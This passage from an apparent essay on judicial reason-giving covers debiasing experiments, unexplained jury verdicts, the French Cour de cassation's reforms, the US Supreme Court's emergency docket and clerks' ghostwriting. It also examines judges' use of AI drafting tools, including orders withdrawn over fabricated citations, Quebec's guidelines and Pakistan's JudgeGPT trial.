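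*Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in Sweden of 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges, ordinary citizens who help to decide cases. The judges had to say whether a witness to an assault was less credible because he had served two years for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. Some had to give reasons on both sides before answering.

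Of the professionals who answered directly, 76 percent thought the record irrelevant, compared with 79 percent of those who gave reasons. Seven of the 143 who answered directly thought it clearly or strongly damaged the witness, and none of the 96 who gave reasons did. Zenker and colleagues call this weak evidence of an effect. The lay judges gave the record more weight than the professionals did, and writing reasons did not help them.

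Requiring reasons could not have removed much bias, since most judges already ignored the record. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Fewer professional judges returned the questionnaire when it asked for reasons, and the researchers excluded anyone who was asked for reasons but gave none. The judges who remained may have been more careful, or less busy, than those who were not asked for reasons. It is also debatable whether giving the record some weight was a mistake.

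### Before or after the decision

Legal reasons can also help a judge reach the result she wanted. Sheppard and Moshirnia (2013), in *For the Sake of Argument*, had law students and recent graduates act as judges in a politically divisive case. Only some received legal arguments. The arguments made a difference only when the law was a clear rule, and then they made participants less likely to follow it and more likely to choose the outcome they preferred. Sheppard and Moshirnia suggest that the arguments let people reach the result they wanted with less effort.

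These participants read other people's arguments instead of writing their own, which may be why the result differs from Liu's. People who have to build an argument may discover that it fails, and they miss that chance when they adopt a finished one. But judges can also produce such arguments themselves, as Liu and Li found in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019).

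So it probably matters whether a judge writes before or after she has made up her mind. Liu tested this in another experiment, in which every judge gave both a verdict and reasons and only the order varied. In the case they were given, a poor man was taking his wife, who was about to give birth, to hospital on his motorcycle when he hit someone. The victim spent 56 days in hospital, and the law required the man to pay for the lost income, though he could not easily afford it. Judges who wrote their reasons first were more inclined to apply the law than those who gave their verdict first.

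Whether applying the law more strictly is an improvement depends on whether one thinks sympathy for the motorcyclist should influence the decision. In *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) studied this conflict between law and sympathy in four preregistered experiments. They tested whether people who have to give reasons are more or less willing to depart from a legal rule when it seems unjust in the case before them. They also tested how giving reasons changes the influence of a precedent, for example whether one court's exception in a hard case leads others to make an exception in an easy case.

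Having to write reasons could plausibly make a person more likely to follow a rule, because a rule is easy to cite, or less likely, because writing gives her room to explain an exception. In their later work, Katz and Zamir contrast people with language models, on which requiring reasons had little effect. The contrast implies that the requirement does change people's decisions, but it does not show in which direction.

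Even when writing first helps, the reasons themselves may not be the cause. In the bribe case, waiting a minute reduced the gap in sentences about as much as writing did. In another experiment, Liu asked some judges to define a difficult legal term unrelated to their case, and they too decided less impulsively than judges who were not asked. Psychologists have often failed to reproduce such effects, known as priming, so the result needs repeating. If it is right, a judge may become more careful merely because something has reminded her to think like a lawyer.

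A judge who must publish her reasons for refusing parole commits herself to those reasons in the next case and gives the prisoner an argument to challenge. Making her wait a minute before ruling would do neither, though it would take much less work and would be enough if the court wanted only to restrain first reactions. The duty to publish does not ensure that she writes before she decides, since she could make up her mind at the hearing and write the opinion that evening. She could still change the ruling while writing, but only if she was willing to treat it as undecided.

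## Courts and juries that give few reasons or none

In England and the United States, a jury can convict someone of murder without giving a reason. Until 2019, France's highest civil and criminal court usually explained its rulings in a single sentence. The US Supreme Court issues many important orders without explanation. These practices have serious defenders, who reject the view that a decision is legitimate only if the people who made it publish their reasons. They mostly argue that something else serves the same purpose as reasons.

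### The general verdict

Juries usually return a *general verdict*, a bare finding of guilty or not guilty on each charge, after deliberating in private. The English judge Lord Justice Auld called it the "oracular verdict". According to Solicitors Journal's *Quixotic endeavours*, revealing a jury's reasons has been an offence in England for centuries. In 1994 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial for Stephen Young, whom a jury had convicted of two murders, because some jurors had used a Ouija board to ask a victim who did it. The court could look into this only because it had happened in a hotel, as the secrecy rule would have prevented an inquiry if the jurors had used the board in the jury room.

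In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), several governments defended unexplained jury verdicts before the European Court of Human Rights. Belgium argued that jurors represent the people, and that drawing them from the people is the main protection against arbitrary justice. Ireland said that secrecy lets jurors speak frankly, and that requiring reasons would change the nature of jury trial. Britain relied on the judge's role in summing up the evidence, explaining what the prosecution has to prove and setting out the steps the jurors should follow. A defendant who has heard this can work out much of what the jurors must have found.

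Jurors may also agree on guilt without agreeing on why. If six believe the eyewitness and six rely on the fingerprints, a joint statement of reasons would be a compromise, like the appeal opinions Wald described. A more controversial defence of verdicts without reasons is that they let jurors acquit someone who plainly broke a law they consider unjust. But all-white juries in the segregated American South also did not have to explain themselves when they acquitted white men of killing Black people.

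Juries can give reasons while keeping their deliberations secret. Spanish jurors list the facts they consider proved and not proved and briefly state the evidence that convinced them, without revealing who argued for what. In 2010, ten European countries had traditional juries, which decide guilt without the judges, but only Spain and the Swiss canton of Geneva required them to give reasons.

### Four questions about Richard Taxquet

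In 2003 Richard Taxquet went on trial in Liège with seven others for the murder of a Belgian politician and the attempted murder of the politician's partner. An anonymous informer had told the police that six people, including Taxquet, had planned the killing. The presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury. Four were about whether Taxquet was guilty of each crime and whether it was premeditated. The wording was the same for all the defendants and covered everything from carrying out the attack to inciting it. The jury answered yes to all four questions about Taxquet, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

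Taxquet could not tell what the jurors thought he had done or what evidence had convinced them. They might have relied on the informer. Investigators had told the court that the informer was not one of the defendants. But in 2006 a co-defendant said on television that he was the informer, and that the state had paid him three million francs, about €74,000, for passing on another defendant's accusations.

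In 2009 seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Belgian jury that convicted Richard Taxquet should have given reasons. Belgium's Court of Cassation then began to overturn convictions without reasons. A year later the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that rehears important cases, held instead that the European Convention on Human Rights does not oblige jurors to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Safeguards that can help ensure this include guidance from the judge, precise questions to the jury and a right of appeal. Taxquet's jury had answered vague questions, and he had no ordinary right of appeal, so the judges unanimously held that his trial was unfair. They contrasted it with the trial of Maurice Papon, an official in wartime France, whose jury had answered 768 questions.

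The Grand Chamber seemed to demand the jury's operative reasons when it objected that Taxquet could not find out which evidence had "ultimately caused" the jury to answer yes, but the safeguards it accepted do not supply them. The 768 answers in Papon's case recorded in detail what the jurors found, but not why. A defendant can use such answers to check whether a verdict is coherent, but not to find out whether a juror convicted him because he looked shifty. Even so, an article whose abstract appeared on ECHR Blog (2011) argued that some of the Grand Chamber's remarks could threaten the traditional jury more than the ruling at first appears to.

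### Reasons from people who were not in the room

The European Court of Human Rights then decided a harder case, *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016). In 2007 Geneviève Lhermitte, who had suffered from depression for years, killed her five children and tried to kill herself. She admitted the killings, so the main dispute at her trial was whether she had been responsible for her actions. Three psychiatrists had reported that her judgment was profoundly impaired but not destroyed. During the trial, her own psychiatrist produced two letters she had written to him shortly before the killings. In one she wrote of suicide and of taking the children with her. The three psychiatrists then changed their minds and agreed that she had been incapable of controlling her actions, but the jury convicted her.

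The jurors had decided guilt by themselves, but three professional judges joined them to choose the sentence. Together they sentenced the defendant to life imprisonment, and their judgment mentioned her resolve and cold blood. Belgium's Court of Cassation treated those remarks as the reason for finding her responsible. The Grand Chamber accepted this by ten votes to seven. The judges who drafted the sentencing judgment had not been present for the deliberation on guilt, but they had sat through the trial and could ask the jurors for their views.

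The dissenters found it hard to accept that people who had not taken part in a decision could supply its reasons. They also cited the Belgian government's concession that it was "not hard to imagine" that the jurors had made up their minds before the psychiatrists changed theirs. If so, the jurors had disregarded crucial evidence, and the remark about cold blood was a post hoc rationalization. The dissenters were right to distrust the remark, because it came from a judgment about a different question, and someone can carry out a plan calmly while severely ill.

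In *Taxquet*, Judge Sverre Erik Jebens doubted that judges who had missed the deliberations could add reasons that truly reflected the jurors' opinion. Under a 2009 Belgian law, judges joined the jurors after the verdict to write down the main reasons. Belgium has dealt with Jebens's concern since 2016 by having the judges attend the deliberation on guilt as well, though only the jurors vote.

In France's assize courts, which try the most serious crimes, judges and jurors deliberate together. Since 2012 a judge has had to write down the reasons for the verdict. Under the rule, quoted in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2017-694 QPC du 2 mars 2018* (2018), a court that convicts must state the main evidence that convinced it on each charge, and that evidence must have come up in the deliberations before the vote. The rule therefore requires the court to give its real reasons, although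 the Ministère de la Justice also sent out a circular with model forms and suggested wording.

*La motivation en actes* (Perrocheau, Zerouki-Cottin and colleagues, 2017) examined how judges applied the rule, drawing on 317 decisions and interviews with about thirty judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court reporters. Just over half of the statements listed the evidence against the accused in as much detail as possible. About one in nine was very brief, and a few contained little more than assertions. The statements depended heavily on the presiding judge. Some judges wrote the statement after the deliberation and showed it to the jurors, who occasionally asked for changes. Others prepared drafts during the hearing, before anyone had voted. A draft written before the vote cannot record what convinced the court, though the judge can correct it later.

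Presiding judges said that telling jurors in advance about the duty to give reasons made them look for evidence and argue from it. Defenders of written reasons hope for this effect on decision-makers. The statements of reasons were less useful for appeals, because defence lawyers and prosecutors often did not read them.

### The single-sentence judgment

The traditional judgment of the French Cour de cassation was a single sentence. Its subject, "the Court", came at the start, and its main verb, "dismisses" or "quashes", came at the end. The clauses between them began with *attendu que* ("whereas") and set out the legal rule, the lower court's findings and whether the two agreed.

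In 2013 the Cour de cassation rejected an objection to an assize court's statement of reasons. Its ruling gave the grounds in "whereas" clauses. In outline, these were that the right people had signed the statement, and that the statement and the answers to the questions allowed the Court to check that the assize court had identified the main evidence. A reader learns which rule the judges applied but very little about why they thought the statement was good enough. French judges do not publish dissents either, so nobody outside the court can tell whether they disagreed.

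The comparative lawyer Mitchel Lasser studied the documents behind such judgments in the 1990s. Before the court rules, one judge writes a report on the case, and an advocate general, who represents neither side, recommends a result. The public saw few of these documents. Lasser found lawyers and judges arguing openly in them about fairness, the needs of society and the likely effects of a ruling. They also discussed earlier cases, which the judgments hardly ever cited.

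The French judges discussed policy among themselves and published a deduction, so they seem to have made an official practice of the concealment the realists alleged. But French lawyers knew the deduction was not the whole argument, and law professors wrote commentaries that supplied what was missing. Lasser thought the French system relied on the training and selection of its judges and on debate among them, while American courts relied more on public argument and signed opinions. Debate inside a court can catch bad arguments before they do harm, but it does little for a losing party who cannot read it.

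In October 2019 the court stopped writing each judgment as a single sentence and began using ordinary prose with numbered paragraphs. In its most important cases, such as those where it departs from its own precedents, it also gives fuller reasons and cites earlier rulings. The court wanted people without legal training, and judges in other countries, to understand its decisions. It also had to weigh competing rights under the European Convention more often, which is hard to do convincingly in a chain of "whereas" clauses. The reform gives readers a better justification, but it does not require the judges to publish everything that persuaded them.

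### Unexplained orders from the US Supreme Court

A party to an American lawsuit can ask the Supreme Court to suspend a lower court's order while the case continues. The justices usually decide such requests quickly, on short written arguments and without a hearing. According to SCOTUSblog, the law professor William Baude named the Court's rulings on these requests, and similar orders, the "shadow docket" in 2015. Some justices prefer "emergency docket" or "interim docket".

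The full Supreme Court ruled on 140 emergency applications in the term that began in October 2024 and 133 in the next, up from about 70 a term five years ago, according to Vladeck (2026) in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*. It granted 31 applications in the first term and 21 in the second. ProPublica found that the October 2024 term was the first in which the Court decided more cases on the emergency docket than after argument. For the October 2025 term, Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* lists only 57 argued cases that the Court decided by written opinion.

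*Introducing the Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack* (Davis, 2026) reports that written opinions accompanied 31 percent of the substantive applications to the Court that it counted, up from 23 percent in 2023 and almost none in 2015–17. But a written opinion can be a dissent, which does not explain why the majority ruled as it did.

The dispute became heated in 2025 because the Court expected other judges to follow these orders. In July it let President Trump remove members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, as it had done for two other agencies in May. The Court wrote that its interim orders do not settle a case but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases" (quoted in NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge*).

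Judges cannot easily tell which cases are alike if they do not know why the Court ruled. The same month, in *McMahon v. New York*, the majority let the administration go ahead with mass layoffs at the Department of Education and gave no reason. It might have thought that the challengers had no right to sue, that they had chosen the wrong forum, or that the layoffs were lawful. A judge considering layoffs at another department would need to know which of these reasons the majority relied on.

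In August, in a case about research grants, Justice Neil Gorsuch rebuked lower courts for failing to follow an earlier interim order about teacher-training grants. Two weeks later Burroughs, the judge in the Harvard case, replied in her ruling that the Supreme Court's interim orders had not been models of clarity. PBS News' *Kagan criticizes fellow justices over lack of explanation* reported that Justice Elena Kagan had also urged her colleagues to be more open. Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended giving little or no explanation, warning that an early written opinion could lock the Court into a hasty view of the case.

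Kavanaugh's worry follows from Schauer's point that people commit themselves when they give reasons. It is a good argument for giving no reasons when an order only keeps things as they are for a few weeks. It is much weaker when the Court tells other judges to treat the order as guidance, because those judges are then bound by a decision whose reasons the justices can still choose later.

Giving no reasons also makes it hard for a court to answer accusations of bias. The Supreme Court sided with the Trump administration 80 percent of the time in emergency rulings over about a year, according to the Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026). A separate count in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026) put the figure above 75 percent. These rates do not prove favouritism, because the administration chooses which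 cases to bring and may have picked its strongest. If the Court had explained each order, readers could at least judge whether the law supported it.

The U.S. Supreme Court continues to rule on some applications without giving reasons. Its *Order List* (2026) for November 2 consists of one sentence denying the federal government's request for an injunction in a case against California. On December 3 the Court denied another application, noting only that Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have granted it for one of the applicants. In August the journalist Jesse Wegman called on Congress to end unexplained rulings, in *Dragging the Supreme Court Out of the Shadows* (2026). Alito said in an autumn interview that the Court cannot stem the rise in emergency appeals, according to PBS News' *Alito says Supreme Court can't stem rise of emergency appeals* (2026).

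### What takes the place of reasons

People may prefer no explanation to a short one. In 2011 Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich asked laypeople to assess court decisions that came with different kinds of reasoning. People who agreed with a result cared little about the reasons for it. Those who disagreed accepted a decision without reasons more readily than one with a single curt reason. Perhaps a lone reason gives people something to object to, and without one they can assume that the judge thought carefully. But the participants had nothing at stake, unlike the litigants in Ginsburg's court, who would not give up an opinion to get a faster ruling. People can also accept a decision that is unsound.

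The time it takes to explain a decision is another excuse for not giving reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors do not, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is more valuable. This excuse is weaker for a language model, which can write an explanation in seconds, though checking whether the explanation is faithful may take much longer.

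The better defences of unexplained decisions point to other protections, some of which an algorithm could also have.

| Protection | Where courts rely on it | Could an algorithm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many deciders | Juries, the US Supreme Court | Partly: several programs can vote, but programs trained on similar data may share the same faults |
| Instructions and precise questions | Juries | Yes: officials can publish the instructions and require a separate answer on each point |
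| Appeal | English and French criminal trials | Yes, if a person with the power to change the result considers the case afresh |
| Internal debate | Juries, the Cour de cassation | Partly: programs can exchange arguments and keep a record, but the arguments may not affect the answer |
| A full decision later | Emergency orders | Yes, if the first decision is temporary and does little lasting harm |

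Even an algorithm with all of these would lack some of what makes juries acceptable. Jurors come from the community in whose name the court punishes people. A jury also disbands after the trial, so a prejudiced jury does not decide later cases, whereas a bank may use the same faulty program for every applicant.

The woman whose loan application the program rejected would benefit from an appeal only if the reviewer looked at her finances independently. An employee who only checked that the program had run correctly would reject her again because of her postcode.

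## Opinions written by law clerks and by AI tools

Law clerks have no vote, but they have drafted American judicial opinions for decades and often supply the reasons in them. Some judges and their staff now use language models as well. A judge who signs such an opinion may believe every word of it, but the text is weaker evidence of how she reached her decision than an opinion she wrote herself.

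### Who votes and who drafts

A law clerk is a legal assistant who works for one judge, often for a year soon after law school. A Supreme Court justice may hire four clerks, and the chief justice five. The clerks summarise requests for review, write memos on pending cases and discuss them with the justice, but only the justices vote. The chief justice then assigns the opinion to a justice in the majority. If the chief is not in the majority, the most senior justice who is assigns it instead. Often a clerk writes the first draft, the justice edits it, and other justices ask for changes before they sign.

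Justice Louis Brandeis once said that the public respected the justices because they were "almost the only people in Washington who do their own work". This has become less true. Clerks began as stenographers in the 1880s, and since the 1950s they have worked more like junior lawyers in a firm. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote his opinions in longhand, but Chief Justice William Rehnquist confirmed that his clerks wrote the first draft in almost all cases, and that the Court sometimes published a draft "relatively unchanged".

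### Counting common words

Few justices have been as open as Rehnquist about their clerks' work, so researchers have looked for signs of clerks' writing in the opinions. Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Judicial Ghostwriting*, counted how often 63 common words, such as "the", "also" and "which", appeared. Writers use these *function words* at fairly steady rates whatever their subject. If several people draft a justice's opinions, the rates should vary more from one opinion to the next.

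For each justice, they first worked out how often each word should appear in an opinion if the justice always used it at the same rate:

expected count = words in the opinion × (all the justice's uses of the word / all words in the justice's opinions)

Suppose "of" makes up 5 percent of a justice's words. A 2,000-word opinion should contain it 100 times. If it appears 110 times, the mismatch is (110 − 100)² / 100 = 1. Rosenthal and Yoon added up these mismatches for every word and every opinion, treating all the remaining words as one extra item. They then divided the total by the amount that chance alone would produce:

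V = sum of (actual count − expected count)² / expected count, divided by 63 × (K − 1)

Here K is the number of opinions. Documents made of randomly chosen words scored about 1, as expected. Holmes scored 1.78, the lowest of any justice, and Sandra Day O'Connor scored 3.85, the highest of the forty most recent justices in the study. Scores were fairly stable from 1900 to 1950 and then rose as clerks were taking on more of the writing. As a check, Rosenthal and Yoon scored two appeals judges known for writing their own opinions. Richard Posner scored 2.60 and Frank Easterbrook scored 2.42, both lower than any justice then on the Court.

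This fits the history, but V also tends to rise with the length of the opinions. If the justice in the example uses "of" 10 percent too often in a 4,000-word opinion, it appears 220 times instead of 200. The mismatch is then 2 instead of 1, even though her usage varied by the same proportion. Majority opinions averaged 1,851 words under Chief Justice Taft in the 1920s and 4,261 under Chief Justice Roberts, so longer opinions may explain much of the rise in V. Posner's and Easterbrook's opinions were also shorter than those of most justices of their time.

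Rehnquist's score also casts doubt on the measure. He scored 3.01, slightly below Antonin Scalia's 3.08, although Scalia had a reputation for taking part in first drafts and Rehnquist said he left them to his clerks. Perhaps Rehnquist edited heavily, or his clerks imitated him well. One of Justice William Brennan's early clerks recalled that Brennan let him and fellow clerk Richard Posner draft opinions because they could "mimic" Brennan's style.

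The justices' styles have not disappeared. When Rosenthal and Yoon trained a program to tell pairs of justices apart by the same 63 words, it identified the author at least 70 percent of the time in 68 of 72 tests. Accounts from justices and clerks are better evidence of ghostwriting than the word counts, which cannot show who wrote any particular opinion.

### Whether clerks change votes

A clerk who drafts an opinion may also have influenced the ruling it explains. One early study, *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, used the party loyalties of 532 former clerks and estimated that clerks' politics had about a third as much effect on votes as the justices' own. But justices tend to hire clerks who agree with them. If a justice drifts to the left and hires more liberal clerks as a result, the clerks will appear to have changed the justice's votes.

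Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, dealt with this by using the timing of appointments. Justices usually choose their clerks a year or two before the clerks start, so each year's clerks reflect the justice's earlier views. The researchers estimated clerks' politics from their political donations, which they could trace for 72 percent of clerks. Using votes from 1960 to 2009, they tested whether a justice voted more conservatively than in the previous term when the new clerks were more conservative than the previous ones.

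The overall effect was small. On average, a justice would cast about 4 percent more conservative votes with his most conservative group of clerks than with his most liberal, or roughly two more votes in every hundred. The difference was 12 percent in closely divided cases, 17 percent in cases that made the front page of the *New York Times*, and 22 percent in cases that experts considered legally important. However, most of the donations came after the clerkship, so working for the justice could have influenced some of them.

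Bonica and colleagues found that clerks had more effect in major cases than in minor ones. If justices were simply leaving decisions to their clerks, the effect should be largest in minor cases that did not interest them, so they concluded that clerks mostly persuade. A justice whom a clerk persuades with a good argument, and who puts that argument in the opinion, is giving a real reason for the vote, even though the clerk thought of it first. The same is true when a justice takes an argument from a lawyer's brief. But the losing side might have won if the justice had hired a different clerk.

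### Adopting someone else's reasons

Suppose the parole judge tells her clerk, who was not at the hearing, only that she is refusing parole. He reads the file, finds the assault and the lack of a home, and writes a sound opinion. She reads it, agrees with it and signs. The opinion leaves out her dislike of the prisoner, but the clerk did not conceal it, because he never knew about it. He has explained why someone might refuse parole on this file.

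The opinion would be much better evidence of her reasons if she had told the clerk that the assault worried her and asked him to develop the point. It would also be better evidence if his memo about the assault had persuaded her before the hearing. The prisoner cannot tell which of the three happened, because the opinion could be the same in each.

The usual defence is that a judge makes the reasons her own by adopting them. When she signs the opinion, she commits herself to the rule about recent assaults as firmly as if she had written it. An appeal court can overturn her for mistakes in the opinion, and she cannot blame the clerk. She can also meet Schwartzman's standard of sincerity, since she believes the reasons are sufficient. Government officials rely on their staff in much the same way, as the Secretary of Agriculture did in *Morgan*.

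This defends the opinion well as a justification but poorly as evidence of what moved the judge, because a skilled drafter can often support either result. If the clerk could have written an equally good opinion granting parole, and the judge would have signed that one after a pleasant hearing, her agreement with the text does little to explain why she denied it. Adoption also depends on careful reading, and a judge who has already decided has little reason to look for faults in a draft that supports her decision.

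Posner criticised judges for delegating opinion writing to clerks because "only the effort to articulate a decision exposes the weak joints in the analysis". A clerk who drafts the opinion may find the weak joints, but the judge can address them only if he tells her and she listens. Rehnquist, who defended delegation, accepted that a justice must keep control of the explanation as well as the outcome.

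### Two withdrawn orders

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, his opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed invented quotations to court opinions and to the defendants. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case and cited statements from four people who did not appear in the record.

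Both judges admitted that staff had used AI after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask them. The committee published their replies in *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Both judges said that the drafts went out before the usual review in their chambers.

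These errors are unusually clear evidence that some of the published reasons were not the real ones, because Wingate could not have been persuaded by witness statements that were not in the record. But the errors are also how people found out about the AI drafts. If the tool had cited only real cases and witnesses, the orders would have looked normal, and nobody would have had a reason to ask who wrote them. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often judges sign AI drafts.

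Neals has since banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI, while Wingate requires a printed copy of every case cited and a second person's review of every draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. FedScoop reported that the court system had sent interim guidance to federal courts on July 31, 2025, allowing judges and staff to use AI while a task force worked on permanent rules. The courts declined to publish the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, but told Grassley that judges are accountable for all work they do with AI. The same article describes a judge named Goddard who openly uses AI for first drafts of orders.

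Grassley argued on the Senate floor that the Senate confirms judges, "not computer software", as quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. The Senate does not confirm law clerks either, so his argument is not a complete objection to AI drafts. It better supports making sure the judge has read them.

### The Fifth Circuit's two rulings

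The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has commented on judges' use of AI twice in 2026. In February, in a dispute over Texas election law, Judge Edith Jones noted that the trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI as an "adjunct" to his work on a Texas election case. She added that it was uncertain whether he meant the case under appeal. In her opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, she warned that the public must not think federal judges outsource their judgment to AI.

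The October ruling concerned Wingate, whose first order drew a complaint from the state in July 2025. He replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date, and called the inaccuracies "clerical". Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that even the corrected order cited a case that does not exist. Wingate later issued a longer-lasting order blocking the law. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled that order and sent the case to a different judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors", including what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it did not punish Wingate.

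Appeal courts usually deal with a bad reason by correcting it or asking the same judge to reconsider. The Fifth Circuit instead reassigned the case, treating the errors as grounds for doubting that Wingate should decide it at all. That is close to the remedy for a bribed judge, although nobody accused him of favouring either side. His admission covered only the early draft of the first order, so the misreadings of precedent may have involved no AI.

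### Quebec's guidelines

Quebec courts faced two similar cases in 2026, both with only indirect evidence of AI use. In March, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a judge's decision cited nonexistent rulings, which led people to suspect AI, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). In April, the province's Superior Court set aside the decision of an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties to a dispute agree to use. *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), by the Canadian law firm BLG, explains that invented sources were central to his reasoning, and that the court inferred from them that he had used AI without proper checks.

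Blake (2026) reports in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* that the court objected not only to the invented sources but also to using AI for decisions that call for discretion, because it is too rigid. The models Katz and Zamir tested were much more rigid than people, which gives this objection some support. But the objection is stronger when a model chooses the result than when it only writes up a result the judge has chosen.

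Four Quebec courts adopted common, non-binding guidelines for judges on August 31, 2026. Under the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, judges should not use AI to assess evidence, determine the outcome or write any part of the reasoning. They may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, except draft judgments, which they should not give to an AI tool at all. They may also ask it for a purely descriptive summary of a document or testimony, and use that summary in the descriptive part of a text after checking it against the source.

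An optional checklist asks whether the judge worked out her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. The guidelines warn of "cognitive anchoring", in which a judge who reads a fluent analysis too early may never form her own view. A judge who follows the checklist will have her own reasons before she reads the tool's, but they may still be rationalizations of the kind of early hunch that worried the realists.

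The guidelines are cautious partly because the courts have no approved AI tool. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial of several tools with 22 volunteer judges from December 2025 to March 2026. The judges used the tools mainly to revise text, and the project's rules excluded the final drafting of judgments. Of the 19 judges who answered the last survey, 63 percent recommended wider use. But the court dropped its plan for a control group, so the results don't show whether the tools improved the judges' judgments.

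### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, and its trial judges have little help with research or drafting. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested whether AI could help them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 models to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that searched about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and statutes and cited the passages it used. They randomly assigned 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups.

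| Group | Judges | Average prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | about 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology | 180 | about 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | none |

In the most quoted result, courts in a district where about a fifth of the judges had received JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved 1,848 more cases a year than they otherwise would have, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals did not rise. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the tool saved about $38.50 in judges' pay.

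These figures look too good to be true. If the extra rulings all came from the fifth of judges with the tool, those judges must have resolved about 30 percent more cases, which is a lot for a program they opened once or twice a week. The estimate compares districts rather than individual judges, and it uses only one year of results after the training. Districts where many judges volunteered may also have differed from the others. The finding that training makes judges use the tool much more is more reliable, because it compares randomly assigned judges directly.

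In the trial, a GPT model also compared opinions that each judge had written before and after the course, with the order hidden. It chose the later opinion about 59 percent of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and specific training, against 42 percent in the group without access. A GPT model might favour prose like its own, but its choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. Better writing is not evidence that the reasons were the judges' real ones, and it could make a rationalization harder to spot.

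In the JudgeGPT chat logs, nearly 60 percent of prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already settled the conclusion or content and asked the program to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, judges left more of the substance to the program, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an opinion with little guidance. Training made judges more likely to settle the matter themselves before asking for text. Mehmood and colleagues welcome this because the judge stays in charge, and they are right that it is safer than letting the program decide. But this way of working also makes it easier to choose a result first and ask for the reasons afterward.

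### A drafter who costs almost nothing

A clerk may need days to write an opinion, and each judge has only a few clerks. A language model can produce a draft in seconds, and if the first is unconvincing, the judge can ask for ten more and sign the best. Judges sometimes report that an opinion "won't write", and this difficulty acts as a check on their decisions partly because trying again takes effort. When the law leaves room for both results, a judge who can keep generating drafts with little effort will almost always get a convincing opinion for either one.

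An AI tool's speed could also help a judge who has not yet decided. She could ask it for the best opinion granting parole and the best one refusing it, and see which she could honestly defend. Even a judge with good clerks would rarely ask them for two full opinions in a routine case.

A clerk can also object. He may have noticed at the hearing that the judge was irritated, and he can tell her that she released a similar man last month. The study of Supreme Court votes suggests that justices sometimes listen to their clerks, especially in important cases. A language model can criticise a draft too, and may do so unprompted. But it has only the information the judge has given it, and if she dislikes the criticism she can start a new conversation, whereas she will still be working with the clerk the next day.

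AI drafting can leave better evidence of how a judge decided, because a chat log can show what she asked for and when, while a conversation with her clerk may leave no record. If the parole judge's first request after the hearing was for "a refusal based on the assault", the log would show that she had already chosen both the result and the reason. It would not show that she disliked the prisoner, and he would probably never see the log, because courts keep judges' deliberations secret.

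## Psychological research on how people explain their own choices

The prisoner might want to ask the parole judge whether she refused him because she disliked him. Courts would not allow the question, but even if they did, her honest answer could be wrong. *Confabulation* is giving a sincere but false account of why one did something. Psychologists have observed it in healthy people by secretly influencing their choices, or secretly switching the outcomes, and then asking for their reasons.

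### Stockings, detergent and an accent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

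In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning a related pair raised the frequency of answers such as "Tide" from 10 to 20 percent on average. The students remembered the pairs but rarely gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

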